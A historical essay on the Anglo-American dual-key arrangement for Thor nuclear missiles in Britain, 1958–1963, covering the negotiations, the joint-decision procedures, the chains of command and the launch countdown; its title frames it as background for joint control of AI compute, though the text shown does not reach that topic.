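# Dual-key control of Thor missiles in Britain, 1958–1963, and what it implies for joint control of AI compute

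## Why Britain manned missiles whose warheads it did not control

Thor was an American nuclear missile that the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated from airfields in eastern England between 1959 and 1963. Britain owned the 60 missiles and British crews ran the countdown, but the United States owned the warheads, and American officers at the sites kept control of them. To launch a missile, an RAF officer and a US Air Force officer each had to turn a separate key, an arrangement called dual key. Two governments that wanted joint control of the largest AI computing clusters would face much the same design problem.

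The scheme grew out of a bargain between the United States, which had a missile but no useful place at home to put it, and Britain, which had airfields but no long-range missile of its own. American law barred the transfer of warheads to other countries.

### The missile and the law

Thor was an intermediate-range ballistic missile. The Federation of American Scientists gives its effective range as 1,500 nautical miles, or about 2,800 kilometres, which was too short to reach the Soviet Union from American soil. Moscow is about 1,300 nautical miles from Norfolk, in eastern England, so Thor could reach it from there.

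The United States accepted this handicap because it was in a hurry. In February 1955 a panel of President Eisenhower's scientific advisers warned that North America was open to surprise attack. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the panel urged an intermediate-range missile because the Air Force could deploy one much sooner than an intercontinental one. The Douglas Aircraft Company won the contract that December. By March 1956 the Air Force was planning to put 120 Thors at three British bases of its nuclear strike force, Strategic Air Command (SAC). Washington formally raised the matter with British ministers some months later.

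American law already required the United States to keep custody of the warheads. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, ended the wartime partnership in which British and American scientists had built the atomic bomb. It prohibited the sharing of nuclear information even with close allies. Congress loosened the rules twice. A new Act in 1954 let American officials tell allies how to carry and deliver American weapons, though not how to make them, but according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it left the section on custody substantially unchanged. In July 1958, five months after the Thor agreement, US Congress' *Public Law 85-479* allowed the president to approve the sale, lease or loan of nonnuclear parts of atomic weapons to a country that had made "substantial progress" with weapons of its own. Britain, which had exploded its first bomb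 in 1952, could qualify for these parts, but the United States still could not transfer a complete warhead.

None of this applied to the rocket. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of debates, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons in April 1957 that American law barred exchanges on the warhead but allowed joint research on the missile. The United States could therefore hand over a Thor much as it might hand over an aircraft, and Britain could own all of it except the nose cone, which held the warhead.

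Custody here means legal and physical possession of the warheads, but not the right to use them. An American officer who locked a warhead store on an RAF airfield had custody of the warheads inside, but he still needed the president's authority before anyone could fire them.

The model for this arrangement was Project E, under which the United States agreed to supply bombs for RAF aircraft. Britain needed them because in the mid-1950s it was building bombers faster than bombs. It had ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, while ministers expected eventually to have 240 V-bombers, its long-range jets. American personnel would store and maintain the American bombs on RAF airfields and release them only if the president decided to do so in an emergency. In December 1956 General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, suggested to his British counterpart that Thor warheads should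 come "under the same terms and conditions". Duncan Sandys, who became minister of defence a few weeks later, agreed.

### From Suez to Sputnik

Donald Quarles, the secretary of the US Air Force, had suggested basing missiles in Britain to the Ministry of Defence in July 1956. Within days Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal. Britain and France invaded that autumn, and American pressure forced them to withdraw. Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October* describes how the crisis interrupted the missile talks, which then became a way to repair the alliance. The Air Ministry, which ran the RAF, was less keen. It had doubts about Thor and feared that buying it would endanger Blue Streak, the missile Britain was developing itself.

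Sandys went to Washington at the end of January 1957, and the Pentagon nearly settled the matter in two days. *Memorandum for the Files* (Martin, 1957) gives a rather exasperated account from the State Department's side. Richard Horner, the Air Force official who chaired the talks, told the British that the offer had no political conditions, and he accepted their draft agreement before the State Department had commented. Martin objected that after Suez the United States might want to think before giving Britain "a completely free hand" with so powerful a weapon. He also thought the missiles were too good a peace offering to give away before Eisenhower and Macmillan met. Eisenhower ended the argument on 1 February. He said he had never approved giving Britain the missiles, called the draft unacceptable, and wanted nothing that would bind the United States before he saw Macmillan in Bermuda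 in March.

The technical staff at the same talks noticed that the Project E model did not fit a missile very well. They wanted Thor ready to fire fifteen minutes after a warning, but moving the missile and setting it up would take several hours. American custody of the nuclear component made that target even harder to meet, and nobody solved the problem in 1957.

Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed in principle at Bermuda that the United States would make "certain guided missiles" available for use by British forces, according to their *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Following the Bermuda Conference* (1957). Eisenhower briefed congressional leaders as soon as he returned, and The Harvard Crimson reported that they left reassured that any warheads would stay in American custody.

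The two governments wanted different things from Thor. Britain saw it as a step towards its own deterrent. When an MP asked Macmillan why he had accepted missiles that were not yet in production, he answered, according to Hansard (1957), "Because it is the quickest way of getting them." He told Parliament the same month that firing them would remain a matter for the two governments for as long as Britain relied on American warheads, "and only so long". That hinted at a British warhead for Thor, but such a warhead would have been heavier and would have cut the range to about 1,250 nautical miles, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist thought such a missile useless. By February 1958 Sandys was telling the Commons that the government had no plan to develop a British warhead for Thor. Thor could still give Britain missile sites and trained crews some years before Blue Streak could be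 ready.

The Americans wanted more striking power close to the Soviet Union while their intercontinental missiles were still in development. But when his State Department colleagues pressed him, Horner conceded that the early Thors would be of doubtful military value, and said he had assumed their main purpose was to improve morale and make the threat look larger.

The Soviet Union sped up the missile plans when it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, showing that its rockets could in time carry a warhead to America. Sir Harold Caccia, the British ambassador in Washington, thought that with luck Britain could "turn this in some way to our special advantage". He had grounds for hope. The US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that one speaker at the White House on 22 October warned that the allies felt increasingly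 dependent on nuclear weapons yet remote from decisions about them, and said it was time to close the missile agreement with Britain. In January 1958 Eisenhower approved a faster timetable, with the first squadron to be ready by the end of that year.

### Why no American crews

The Air Force originally planned eight squadrons, four American and four British, with American crews at first manning two of the British ones. Eisenhower cut the planned force from 120 missiles to 60 in March 1957, days after the Bermuda conference, but the idea of American squadrons in Britain lasted until the autumn.

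The proposal for American crews failed because of British politics. The Labour opposition was already attacking the government for knowing too little about American nuclear operations from British soil and having too little control over them. American missile crews would have made that attack much easier, and the RAF also disliked the idea. The Americans dropped the proposal on 12 October 1957, eight days after Sputnik's launch. They now needed British sites and goodwill more than they needed American crews.

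As late as February 1958, the draft agreement still provided for the US Air Force to man the first squadron if the RAF had not finished its training. Twigge and Scott record that Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower on 16 February to have the provision removed, and the Americans gave way. The two governments signed the agreement on 22 February. Two days later, Sandys assured the Commons that the American government had not asked to man missiles in Britain (Hansard, 1958). Although this fairly described the signed agreement, it was a poor account of the negotiations.

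### The force and who paid for it

The agreement brought 60 missiles to Britain, each with a warhead of 1.44 megatons, roughly a hundred times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. RAF Bomber Command, which also ran the V-bombers, spread them across twenty squadrons of three missiles each. Each complex had five squadrons, one at a main base and four at disused wartime airfields nearby. The Harrington Museum lists the sites and each complex's completion date.

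| Main base | Satellite sites | Building finished |
|---|---|---|
| Feltwell, Norfolk | Shepherd's Grove, Tuddenham, Mepal, North Pickenham | December 1958 |
| Hemswell, Lincolnshire | Bardney, Caistor, Coleby Grange, Ludford Magna | April 1959 |
| Driffield, Yorkshire | Catfoss, Carnaby, Breighton, Full Sutton | September 1959 |
| North Luffenham, Rutland | Harrington, Polebrook, Melton Mowbray, Folkingham | January 1960 |

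The first missile reached Feltwell quickly, on 19 September 1958, while Thor was still in development. The crews took longer to get ready, and in May 1959 British and American officers agreed privately that the RAF could not yet launch a Thor without American help. According to the Federation of American Scientists, SAC handed over the first complex on 22 June 1959 and the fourth, which completed the force, on 22 April 1960. The museum lists every squadron as operational by 1 December 1959, but the builders did not leave North Luffenham until eight weeks after that, so the April 1960 date is safer.

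Under the UK Foreign Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), the United States supplied the missiles, their specialized equipment and help with training. Britain provided the sites and supporting facilities, and took ownership of the missiles once it could man them. Sandys put the British share at about £10 million. When George Brown, for Labour, asked whether this was the limit of Britain's "investment in American obsolescence", Sandys replied that it was the whole of the capital cost. That figure excluded wages for the roughly 4,000 officers and men Thor needed, about 1,000 at each complex. The United States also undertook to pay for maintenance for five years, and the prospect of losing that support helped bring about Thor's withdrawal in 1963.

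### Two kinds of veto

British crews manned the missiles and American officers controlled the warheads, so each government could stop a launch. Macmillan told the Commons in April 1957 that only British personnel would fire the missiles, but that the United States would control the warhead and would "to that extent" have "a negative control" (Hansard, 1957).

A more exact name for this sort of negative control is a physical veto, the power to prevent use by withholding something the equipment needs. Each officer at a Thor site had this power, whatever the other's government wanted. The American could keep the warhead unarmed by withholding his key, and the RAF officer could keep the launch sequence from starting by withholding his.

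Britain had a political veto over the American bombers on its airfields, meaning that it could refuse consent that the Americans had promised to seek before using them. Under an understanding that went back to Clement Attlee and Harry Truman, the two governments would decide jointly whether to use the bases in an emergency. But American crews flew the bombers, American officers kept the bombs, and no British officer held anything that a crew needed to take off. If a prime minister refused consent, he would have to trust the Americans to respect the refusal.

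In February 1958 the Labour MP Brown pointed out that Britain would have much less control over Thor than over the V-bombers. He was right, at least about V-bombers carrying British bombs, which Britain could use without anyone else's key. His colleague Frank Beswick went further and suggested that Britain was supplying labour and money for purposes that only the Americans could decide. This overstated American control, because custody of the warheads let Washington prevent a launch but not order one, since the men at the consoles were British. Thor also gave Britain a stronger position than it had with the American bombers based in the country. The Thor agreement required a joint decision to launch, as the older understanding did for the bombers, but it also gave an RAF officer a key.

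## What the two governments promised each other

A rule required both governments to decide before anyone launched the missiles. British ministers took it from an earlier understanding about American bombers and changed very little of the wording. For the first four months, the governments had no agreed procedure for applying it.

### The formula for the bomber bases

American bombers returned to eastern England in 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The British government called this a goodwill and training visit, but the bombers stayed. Simon Duke's *United States Defence Bases in the United Kingdom* (1985) traces how the Korean War pushed Attlee to meet Truman in December 1950 and settle the terms on which the United States could fight from British bases. That meeting, and a later one between Truman and Winston Churchill, produced the formula that use of the bases would be "a matter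 for joint decision" in light of the circumstances at the time. Duke calls the arrangement a "gentleman's agreement" and notes that people have interpreted the words differently at different times.

According to *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation over Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Jones, 2011), British governments in the early 1950s pressed for a formal agreement that the Americans would consult them before any use of the bomb. The Americans were determined to keep that decision to themselves. The narrower formula for the bases gave a prime minister a say only in whether American bombers attacked from Britain.

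### Macmillan's amendment

By late January 1958 the negotiators had a draft technical agreement for Thor. Twigge and Scott record that the draft's first clause followed the understanding on the bomber bases, and that the draft was the first document to set out a dual-key procedure. It also tied the missiles to SAC's chain of command rather than to that of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the American general who led NATO's forces there. During the talks, the British had asked for a paragraph that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any missiles on American bases. The word "appear" suggests that ministers were thinking of Parliament at least as much as of the Americans.

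The Americans then told the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, that they would not deploy the missiles unless the agreement referred to Article 5 of the NATO treaty. Under Article 5 the allies treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, though each may choose the response it thinks necessary. The American draft made the use of Thor a joint decision, to be taken "as is deemed appropriate at the time", but it also spelled out the passage about an attack on all.

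In his *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (1958), dated 16 February, Macmillan objected that the proposed wording would "lead some people to think that the missiles will be launched automatically" if the Soviet Union attacked any ally, though he admitted that a careful reader would not think so. His own version, which became paragraph 7 of the agreement, made launching the missiles "a matter for joint decision by the two governments", taking into account the circumstances at the time and "having regard to" their undertaking in Article 5. He offered to explain Article 5 to Parliament if anyone asked, but saw no point in "provoking unnecessary discussion".

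John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, and Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, both preferred the American draft. They advised Eisenhower to accept the change anyway, because it kept the reference to Article 5. The final text included all of Macmillan's wording.

Britain gained the most from the amendment. It kept the familiar formula and could refuse to launch even if the Soviet Union attacked another ally. The Americans got their link to the alliance, but it was weak because it only created a duty to have regard to the treaty. They gave up nothing on custody of the warheads.

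Macmillan's version was also narrower in that it covered only the decision to launch the missiles, while the American draft had covered their "operational use". The memorandum that the UK Foreign Office published did not require either government to consult the other before raising the missiles' readiness.

He also removed the word "indefinitely" from paragraph 10 because his critics would use it against him. The agreement would instead run for at least five years, after which either government could end it on six months' notice. Until February 1963, neither government could withdraw from the joint decision without the other's consent.

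Much of the letter was about how the agreement would look at home. Macmillan wanted the provision for American crews removed from the text, but he was willing to settle the matter "quietly between ourselves" if the need arose. He warned that there would be "hell to pay" if any official on either side mentioned the possibility in public.

### What Sandys told the Commons

Sandys presented the agreement on 24 February. According to Hansard, he told MPs that the missiles would not be launched "except by a joint positive decision of both Governments". The word "positive", which does not appear in the agreement, makes the promise stronger because silence from London or Washington cannot count as consent. But a government that has been destroyed or is out of contact cannot consent either, so an enemy could prevent a launch by cutting off either capital.

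George Brown asked how the two governments would take the decision and "what the machinery will be". He also wanted an assurance that SACEUR would not control the sites. Sandys replied that there would be special arrangements for rapid consultation, but did not think the House would expect details. Bomber Command would have operational control, and it was already coordinating its plans with SAC.

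Another Labour MP, George Chetwynd, asked whether the decision would be political or military, and at what level it would be made. Sandys answered that the governments would make it in the same manner as under the Attlee–Truman agreement. When Leslie Hale asked what those arrangements were, Sandys did not really answer. He repeated that both governments would have to make a positive declaration, "and I stress 'Governments', not military commanders".

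That assurance may have been too strong. According to Twigge and Scott, by the Cuban crisis of 1962 the head of Bomber Command held delegated authority to attack the Soviet Union under certain conditions. If that authority covered Thor, he could have given British consent to a launch, but he would still have needed American consent.

The government's account did not get much clearer over the following weeks. On 12 March Geoffrey de Freitas complained that Americans still seemed to think they had operational control, citing remarks by a US colonel in Washington. According to Hansard, the junior air minister, Charles Orr-Ewing, replied that the colonel had been talking about installing the missiles, and that Sandys had promised "joint operational control". But Sandys had assigned operational control to Bomber Command and had used "joint" only for the decision to launch. De Freitas insisted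 that the colonel had referred specifically to operations, and asked again how the arrangement would work.

Around the same time, a friendly MP invited Sandys, in a written question in Hansard, to clear up "continued misunderstanding". Sandys repeated his February statement almost word for word. In November another MP asked how the arrangements for controlling Thor differed from those in Command Paper 366, the White Paper that contained the agreement. Sandys answered, according to Hansard, that there had been no change. This was true of the White Paper, but by then the two governments' secret procedure for taking the joint decision had been in place for five months.

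### The Murphy–Dean agreement

The secret procedure was the Murphy–Dean agreement, a report that an American and a British official signed on 7 June 1958. Jones (2024), in *A matter of joint decision*, traces it to the British government's need to draw up its first procedures for nuclear retaliation, and shows that MPs were also pressing ministers to reach an agreement on consultation. The MPs' questions in the Commons therefore had some effect, although they could not see the agreement.

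Macmillan proposed the talks to Eisenhower on 24 April. On 14 May the British Embassy in Washington gave the Americans a paper, *Launching of Nuclear Reprisal* (1958), with a suggested British procedure. Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official, and Sir Patrick Dean, the diplomat who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, then worked out the US and UK Governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958). Macmillan reached the White House two days after they signed it. Dulles told reporters the talks there had been "of a rambling character". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit lists nuclear weapons among the subjects, along with Cyprus, Lebanon and General de Gaulle.

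Murphy and Dean applied their procedures to the Thor force, the SAC units based in Britain and some of the RAF's V-bombers. Jones explains that the agreement extended to British forces with American warheads, and some V-bombers would carry American bombs under Project E. Their inclusion is still surprising, because three weeks earlier the embassy had described the V-bombers as "under the sole control of the United Kingdom Government". In a summary of his research for the Mershon Center's *International History Seminar* (2024), Jones concludes that the government's claim to nuclear independence in these years rested on "very shaky foundations".

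**Strategic warning** meant intelligence that an enemy intended to attack, received in time to prepare. In Britain it would go to the Joint Intelligence Committee, and the RAF would bring as many bombers as possible to readiness. The embassy's paper gives more detail. The committee would alert certain ministers, the Chiefs of Staff and American intelligence. The Chief of the Air Staff, the head of the RAF, would at once take whatever steps he could without attracting notice, and the Cabinet would meet to consider any steps the public would see. A warning centre in Washington would pass the intelligence to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council, and the Americans would share it with London. The president and the prime minister would then consult about a joint decision.

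**Tactical warning** meant that radar or some other source showed an attack to be imminent or already under way. Under the embassy's scheme, the head of Fighter Command would immediately tell the Air Ministry, Bomber Command and the headquarters of the SAC units in Britain. The Chief of the Air Staff would order the V-bombers to be ready for take-off, and could launch them on his own authority, before any political decision, to save them from destruction on the ground. SAC's commander could do the same with his alert force. The crews would fly towards their targets but would not cross a set line without further orders, a procedure that SAC called positive control.

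After either kind of warning, the president and the prime minister would "speak personally with each other" and make the joint decision. Once they agreed, the prime minister would authorize the chairman of the Chiefs of Staff Committee to carry out the war plans, and the president would authorize the Joint Chiefs to do the same.

The British and American annexes describe this last step differently. In the British annex, the prime minister's order follows "agreement" between the leaders. In the American annex, the president speaks to the prime minister, and the Joint Chiefs then act "upon the President's authorization". The main report makes clear that a joint decision was necessary, but the American annex included no step for the Joint Chiefs to check that the prime minister had agreed. This mattered for SAC's bombers in Britain, because their crews needed only an order from the president,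 whereas a Thor also needed an order through the British chain of command.

### What the agreement left out

Murphy and Dean excluded all American nuclear forces outside the United Kingdom and every British force except the Thors and the V-bombers on their list. A prime minister who refused to launch Thor could not stop the United States from attacking the Soviet Union with its forces elsewhere, after which the Soviet Union might well attack Britain anyway. His veto covered 60 missiles and some airfields but not the decision to go to war, as the Cuban crisis later showed.

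The United States also kept the right to withdraw its air force units from Britain and "redeploy such units elsewhere". Murphy and Dean treated this as obvious, using the words "of course". For the bombers it was a serious gap, since if Britain refused, an American commander could fly his aircraft to a base in another country and attack from there. He could not do this with Thor, because the missiles belonged to Britain and depended on fixed launch sites.

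Murphy and Dean left the procedure for tactical bombers, the shorter-range aircraft assigned to SACEUR, to a later review. The British believed that SACEUR, as the commander of American forces in Europe, could order those forces to repel an attack on them without asking anyone. But if the American tactical bombers were in Britain, their use of the bases still required a joint decision.

The agreement also covered only the response to a Soviet attack. The embassy had argued that if the West decided to use strategic nuclear weapons first, perhaps to stop a conventional invasion, the governments would have time to consult in the normal way. The February agreement still required a joint decision to launch Thor in that case, but the new procedures would not apply.

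### How binding was it?

According to William Burr of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, Macmillan sought a commitment from the United States on the use of its nuclear forces in Britain, as earlier prime ministers had. Burr wrote on the archive's blog, Unredacted, that what Macmillan got "was not a binding agreement", since a joint decision would depend on "the circumstances at the time".

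The phrase Burr relies on can be read in two ways. On the British reading, the circumstances affect what the two leaders decide, but they must still decide together. An American president in a hurry might instead conclude that some circumstances left no time to ask. Burr seems closer to the British reading in *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles* (2021), where he writes that Murphy–Dean confirmed a British "joint decision" on the use of any American nuclear weapons based in Britain.

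The form of the document supports his earlier view. Murphy and Dean were officials reporting to their leaders on talks. They described procedures that the two governments found "mutually understood and mutually consistent", which is weaker than a promise to follow them. The signed report was also secret, and the United States did not declassify it in full until 1999, so for four decades no MP could have accused either government of breaking it.

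The duty to decide jointly had a firmer basis for Thor than for the American bombers. The February agreement was an exchange of notes that expressly constituted "an Agreement" between the two governments, and Britain published it in its Treaty Series. The duty therefore rested on a public agreement in the case of the missiles, and Murphy–Dean only supplied the method. For the bombers, Murphy–Dean rested on the older and much vaguer understanding.

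Jones notes that successive presidents and prime ministers updated and reaffirmed Murphy–Dean, and in 1983 the two governments revised it to cover cruise missiles, so they presumably thought it meant something. It gave a prime minister an agreed procedure to point to, and it would have made an American decision to bypass him a plain breach of faith. But it was only a political veto, and Thor was the only weapon for which he also had the RAF officer's key.

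### Forty minutes to decide

Even if both governments meant to keep their promise, they would need time to do so. British Embassy officials warned in *Launching of Nuclear Reprisal* that radar might allow "as little as forty minutes" for the decision. They thought a complete surprise attack unlikely but did not want to rely on intelligence for extra time, so they argued that the whole procedure should fit within the radar warning. They also assumed that neither government would take the final decision until it had confirmed that the Soviet Union had launched an attack, and waiting for confirmation would use up some of the forty minutes.

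In that time, Fighter Command had to raise the alarm, the Chief of the Air Staff had to find the prime minister, and ministers and the Chiefs of Staff had to gather. Someone then had to reach the president by telephone, quite possibly in the middle of the night in Washington. If all this took ten minutes, which is probably optimistic, the leaders would have had thirty minutes left to decide about the bombers, and the crews could spend some of that time flying to the stop line.

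A missile could not be recalled after launch, so the leaders had to agree before it left. Thor's countdown took about fifteen minutes, which left them only about fifteen minutes to talk if the missiles were to leave before the first bombs fell. The table repeats this calculation for shorter warnings, again allowing ten minutes to gather ministers and connect the call. The forty-minute figure comes from the embassy, and the four-minute figure is the "four-minute warning" that became a British catchphrase for missile attack. The rows between them show how short the warning can get before no time is left to talk.

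| Warning of attack | Left after a 15-minute countdown | Left for the two leaders to talk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 25 minutes | 10 minutes | None |
| 15 minutes | None | None (10 minutes short) |
| 4 minutes | None (11 minutes short) | None (21 minutes short) |

On these assumptions, with less than 25 minutes' warning, the leaders would have no time to consult before they had to order the launch. With less than 15 minutes, the missiles could not launch in time even if the leaders agreed as soon as the alarm sounded. Crews could save some time by starting the countdown early and holding it short of launch, but someone would have to order this before the leaders had decided.

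The embassy's officials wrote that once ballistic missiles became the main threat, "different arrangements will of course be needed". Yet the procedure in the report that Murphy and Dean signed three weeks later, which covered the Thor force by name, still depended on a personal conversation between the two leaders. The UK Government (1960) published an agreement with the United States to build a missile-warning radar at Fylingdales Moor in Yorkshire, under RAF command. A better radar could detect the missiles sooner, but it would still allow less time than the forty minutes that the bombers had allowed.

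The two governments could therefore realistically make a joint decision only during the strategic warning, when their leaders could agree in advance what to do if the radar showed an attack. But they would then be deciding before they had the confirmation that the British procedure assumed, and if they waited for it, they would probably lose the missiles on the ground. The shorter warning did not weaken the veto, because under Sandys's "joint positive decision" a government that ran out of time had in effect refused.

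## From the order to the launch: two chains of command and two keys

If the president and the prime minister agreed in time, their joint decision went out as two orders, one down each country's chain of command. The orders came together only at the launch site, with the two officers who held the keys.

### Two orders for one missile

The two air forces set out the channels in a technical agreement of 26 June 1958, less than three weeks after Murphy and Dean signed their report. As Twigge and Scott describe it, the American order would go from SAC's headquarters to the 7th Air Division, SAC's command in Britain, and then directly to the squadrons. At the same time, the British order would go from the Air Ministry to Bomber Command and then directly to the squadrons.

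According to the Harrington Museum, the RAF crew would receive the prime minister's order as a coded message from Bomber Command at High Wycombe, west of London. The American officer would receive the president's order in a separate, similarly coded message from the 7th Air Division, also at High Wycombe.

Each officer checked the order from his own side. Neither Twigge and Scott nor the Harrington Museum describes either officer checking the other's message. The American annex to the Murphy–Dean agreement had a similar gap, but it mattered less at a Thor site because, if the prime minister had refused, the RAF officer would have had no valid order, and the American officer could not have launched the missile alone, even with a valid order of his own.

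Bomber Command could send the launch order to each squadron from its own operations room, and alternative routes allowed a subordinate headquarters to take over if the Soviet Union destroyed the main one. Twigge and Scott mention no such fallback for the 7th Air Division. If SAC had none, a single bomb on High Wycombe might have left the squadrons able to receive a British order but not the American one they also needed to launch.

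### Who was at the site

Each site's three missiles lay in shelters behind a chain-link fence. The crew controlled them from a trailer up to 457 metres away, the furthest the cable in Douglas's standard kit would reach. An RAF flight lieutenant led the crew as launch control officer. An airman of about warrant officer's rank operated the console, and technicians looked after the equipment.

The American authentication officer belonged to the same crew and was the only American who took part in the launch procedure. The Harrington Museum notes that the trailer had an annexe, a local addition to the American design, with an office and rest room for the British crew and the American officer.

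An officer equivalent in rank to a US Air Force captain therefore held Britain's physical veto. His squadron commander did not have to be there. In the Harrington Museum's *Memories of RAF Harrington 1959 to 1963*, a former commander recalls that the authorities decided rather late that he should live within easy reach of his squadron, and that he had moved to another job by the time they had built a house in the village.

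George Stalker, a former launch control officer, told Twigge and Scott that RAF officers wore their keys around their necks. The American key normally stayed in a locked safe.

The public saw a more British picture of the launch procedure. The commentary in Learning on Screen's newsreel *R.A.F. Get Rocket* describes a launch drill at Feltwell when the RAF had 45 of its 60 missiles, so it probably dates from early 1960. The commentator introduces "the launch control officer and his colleagues" and credits America with supplying the rockets, but does not mention an American at the controls.

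When SAC handed over the first squadron in June 1959, it gave its own detachment four tasks, which the Federation of American Scientists lists:

- to keep custody of the warheads and re-entry vehicles (the nose cones that carried them) and maintain them
- to receive American orders to release the warheads, and act on them
- to operate the US Air Force's communications
- to train the RAF.

Washington had its own communications, so it did not have to rely on RAF signallers to tell its officer what the president had decided. According to the Harrington Museum, the sites used radio links and telephones supplied by the General Post Office, the British state telephone service, so some American messages may still have travelled over British lines. The RAF could not have launched a missile in 1959 without the training, even though training looks like the least important of the four tasks.

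### Fifteen minutes in five phases

Before an order came, the missile lay horizontally in its shelter. The crew watched the electrical supply that kept the gyroscopes in its guidance system at an exact temperature, a job they called "bird watching". Under the readiness plan of July 1960, 40 missiles were thirty minutes from launch, and an alert would bring as many as possible to fifteen minutes. That figure assumed that the warhead was already on the missile, as the two governments decided in 1960 that it should be.

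The Harrington Museum describes the countdown as an automatic sequence in five phases:

1. The system checked the equipment and the targeting data, and aligned the guidance.
2. The shelter rolled back and a hydraulic erector raised the missile upright. The system also tested the engine's steering movement.
3. The missile took on kerosene and liquid oxygen, and the erector came down again.
4. The missile switched to its own power supply. The system tested the steering again and checked the target, and the American officer turned his key from "Peace" to "War".
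5. The system topped up the liquid oxygen, checked a valve and pressurized the tanks. The engine then started and the missile lifted off.

A Thor was kept mostly empty in its shelter, since propellant made up about 98,000 of its 110,000 pounds at launch. Crews became a little faster with practice. By August 1961 they needed thirteen or fourteen minutes, according to an Air Ministry paper that Twigge and Scott cite. Stalker told Twigge and Scott that engineers modified the missiles in the Driffield complex so that crews could load propellant while the missile was still being raised upright, which cut the time to nine minutes.

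The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor* gives the flight time as about 18 minutes, so the warhead would reach its target roughly 33 minutes after the countdown began. A punched film strip steered the missile for the first 108 seconds. After that, the guidance system took over, shut down the engines at around 160 seconds and sent the warhead its final arming signal. The warhead then separated and fell unguided.

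In January 1959 the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked whether anyone could recall a missile launched in error, or blow it up in mid-air. George Ward, the secretary of state for air, replied that the procedures for handling and control ensured that no missile could be launched in error (Hansard, 1959). He did not answer the question about blowing one up, but according to the Harrington Museum, the combat version of Thor did not carry a destruct system. In California, where RAF crews launched missiles for training, a safety officer destroyed one 26 seconds into its flight when it went off course. Nobody could have destroyed a missile launched from Norfolk that way, so the two keys were close to the last control either government had.

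### When the British key turned

Accounts differ on whether the British key began the countdown or fired the engine at the end of it. According to the Harrington Museum, the countdown began when the British launch control officer turned his key to "START", and the American officer turned his in the fourth phase. Stalker's list of the phases, which Twigge and Scott print, puts both key turns at the end, in the fifth phase: "Authenticated launch codes received. Keys turned and engine started."

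The museum's version is better supported. Twigge and Scott write that the British key "initiated the missile launch sequence", and a few paragraphs earlier they use "launch sequence" for the whole fifteen minutes. Their summary therefore agrees with the museum rather than with the list they print. The museum's account is also more specific, giving the markings on the switches and placing the two keys in different phases. A third account, NASASpaceflight's *The evolution of Thor* (2018), mentions "separate keys to enable launch and to arm the nuclear weapon", which would fit either version.

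Stalker did the job, though, so his evidence deserves some weight. His list would make sense if, in a crisis, crews began the countdown on an alert and received the launch order during it. Or he may have shortened the procedure when he described it many years later. No published account settles the point.

The two versions imply different British vetoes. If both keys were turned at the end, each government could withhold its key until the missile was ready to launch. If the British key came first, the RAF officer turned it about a quarter of an hour before lift-off, while the American officer held his until about the last three minutes. A prime minister who changed his mind in between could have stopped the launch only by having the RAF crew halt the countdown from the console, which they could do at certain points.

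### What the American key did

Turning the American key to "War" was necessary to arm the warhead but not sufficient, because the guidance system sent the final arming signal only after the missile had been in flight for some time.

According to the Harrington Museum, the countdown also could not progress to a launch until the American had turned the key. Twigge and Scott likewise describe the system as giving each government a physical veto over the launch as well as the explosion. If the key had only armed the warhead, a British crew could have fired a Thor with an unarmed warhead. Soviet commanders who saw it coming could not have known it was unarmed, and they might have replied with armed warheads.

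The four possible cases follow from what each key did. No source describes what would happen if only the American key were turned, so that row is an inference.

| Keys turned | The missile | The warhead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stays in its shelter | Stays unarmed | Harrington Museum |
| British only | Rises and takes on propellant, but the engine does not start | Stays unarmed | Harrington Museum |
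| American only | Stays in its shelter, because no countdown has begun | Goes to "War", but never receives the final arming signal | Inference from the functions of the two keys |
| Both | Lifts off about fifteen minutes after the British key turns | Arms fully in flight | Harrington Museum; Twigge and Scott |

If Stalker's version is right, the first row changes because the crew could raise and fuel the missile before either key turned, but the result is still no launch. As for the American key alone, a 1960 fault that accidentally armed a Thor suggests that the arming circuit could work without a launch.

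Each government's key controlled the part of the weapon that it owned. The British key controlled the rocket, and the American key controlled the warhead and, through it, the last step of the launch. The American officer therefore could not move a missile, but the RAF could roll back the shelters, raise the missiles and bring them within minutes of firing without American agreement. Anyone on the road outside could see these preparations.

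Minuteman, the American intercontinental missile that came into service in the 1960s, also had two keys, but they protected a single government against an officer who acted alone. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, two officers of the same crew turned their keys simultaneously. The keys were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, and a crew in another launch centre or an airborne command post also had to concur. Thor's two keys protected the British and American governments against each other. They could do this even though the keys did different jobs at different times, as long as the missile needed both.

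### Holding short of launch

Thor crews could pause the countdown, which gave them a rough equivalent of the bombers' positive control. Twigge and Scott put the two possible holds at eight minutes from launch, when the missile was upright with empty tanks, and at two minutes, when it was upright with full tanks. Using average countdown times, the Harrington Museum puts them at just over six minutes and just under three. Faster crews would explain why the museum's first hold is closer to launch than Twigge and Scott's, but not why its second is further away. The two-minute figure may have been a target, since in 1959 the RAF was still waiting for research to show whether the second hold was feasible.

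The RAF wanted to use the holds to keep the missiles in step with the bombers. In August 1959 the Vice-Chief of the Air Staff, Air Marshal Edmund Hudleston, wrote to Sir Kenneth Cross, the new head of Bomber Command, that he wanted the Thors brought to eight minutes when the V-bombers left on positive control, and some of them to two if the research succeeded. If Britain then decided not to recall the bombers, it would have to commit the missiles too. "It is one and the same decision," he wrote. He added that the Air Ministry was urgently considering how to bring "the political machinery into line with the readiness of the weapon". Murphy and Dean had signed their procedure fourteen months earlier, and the RAF evidently thought it was too slow.

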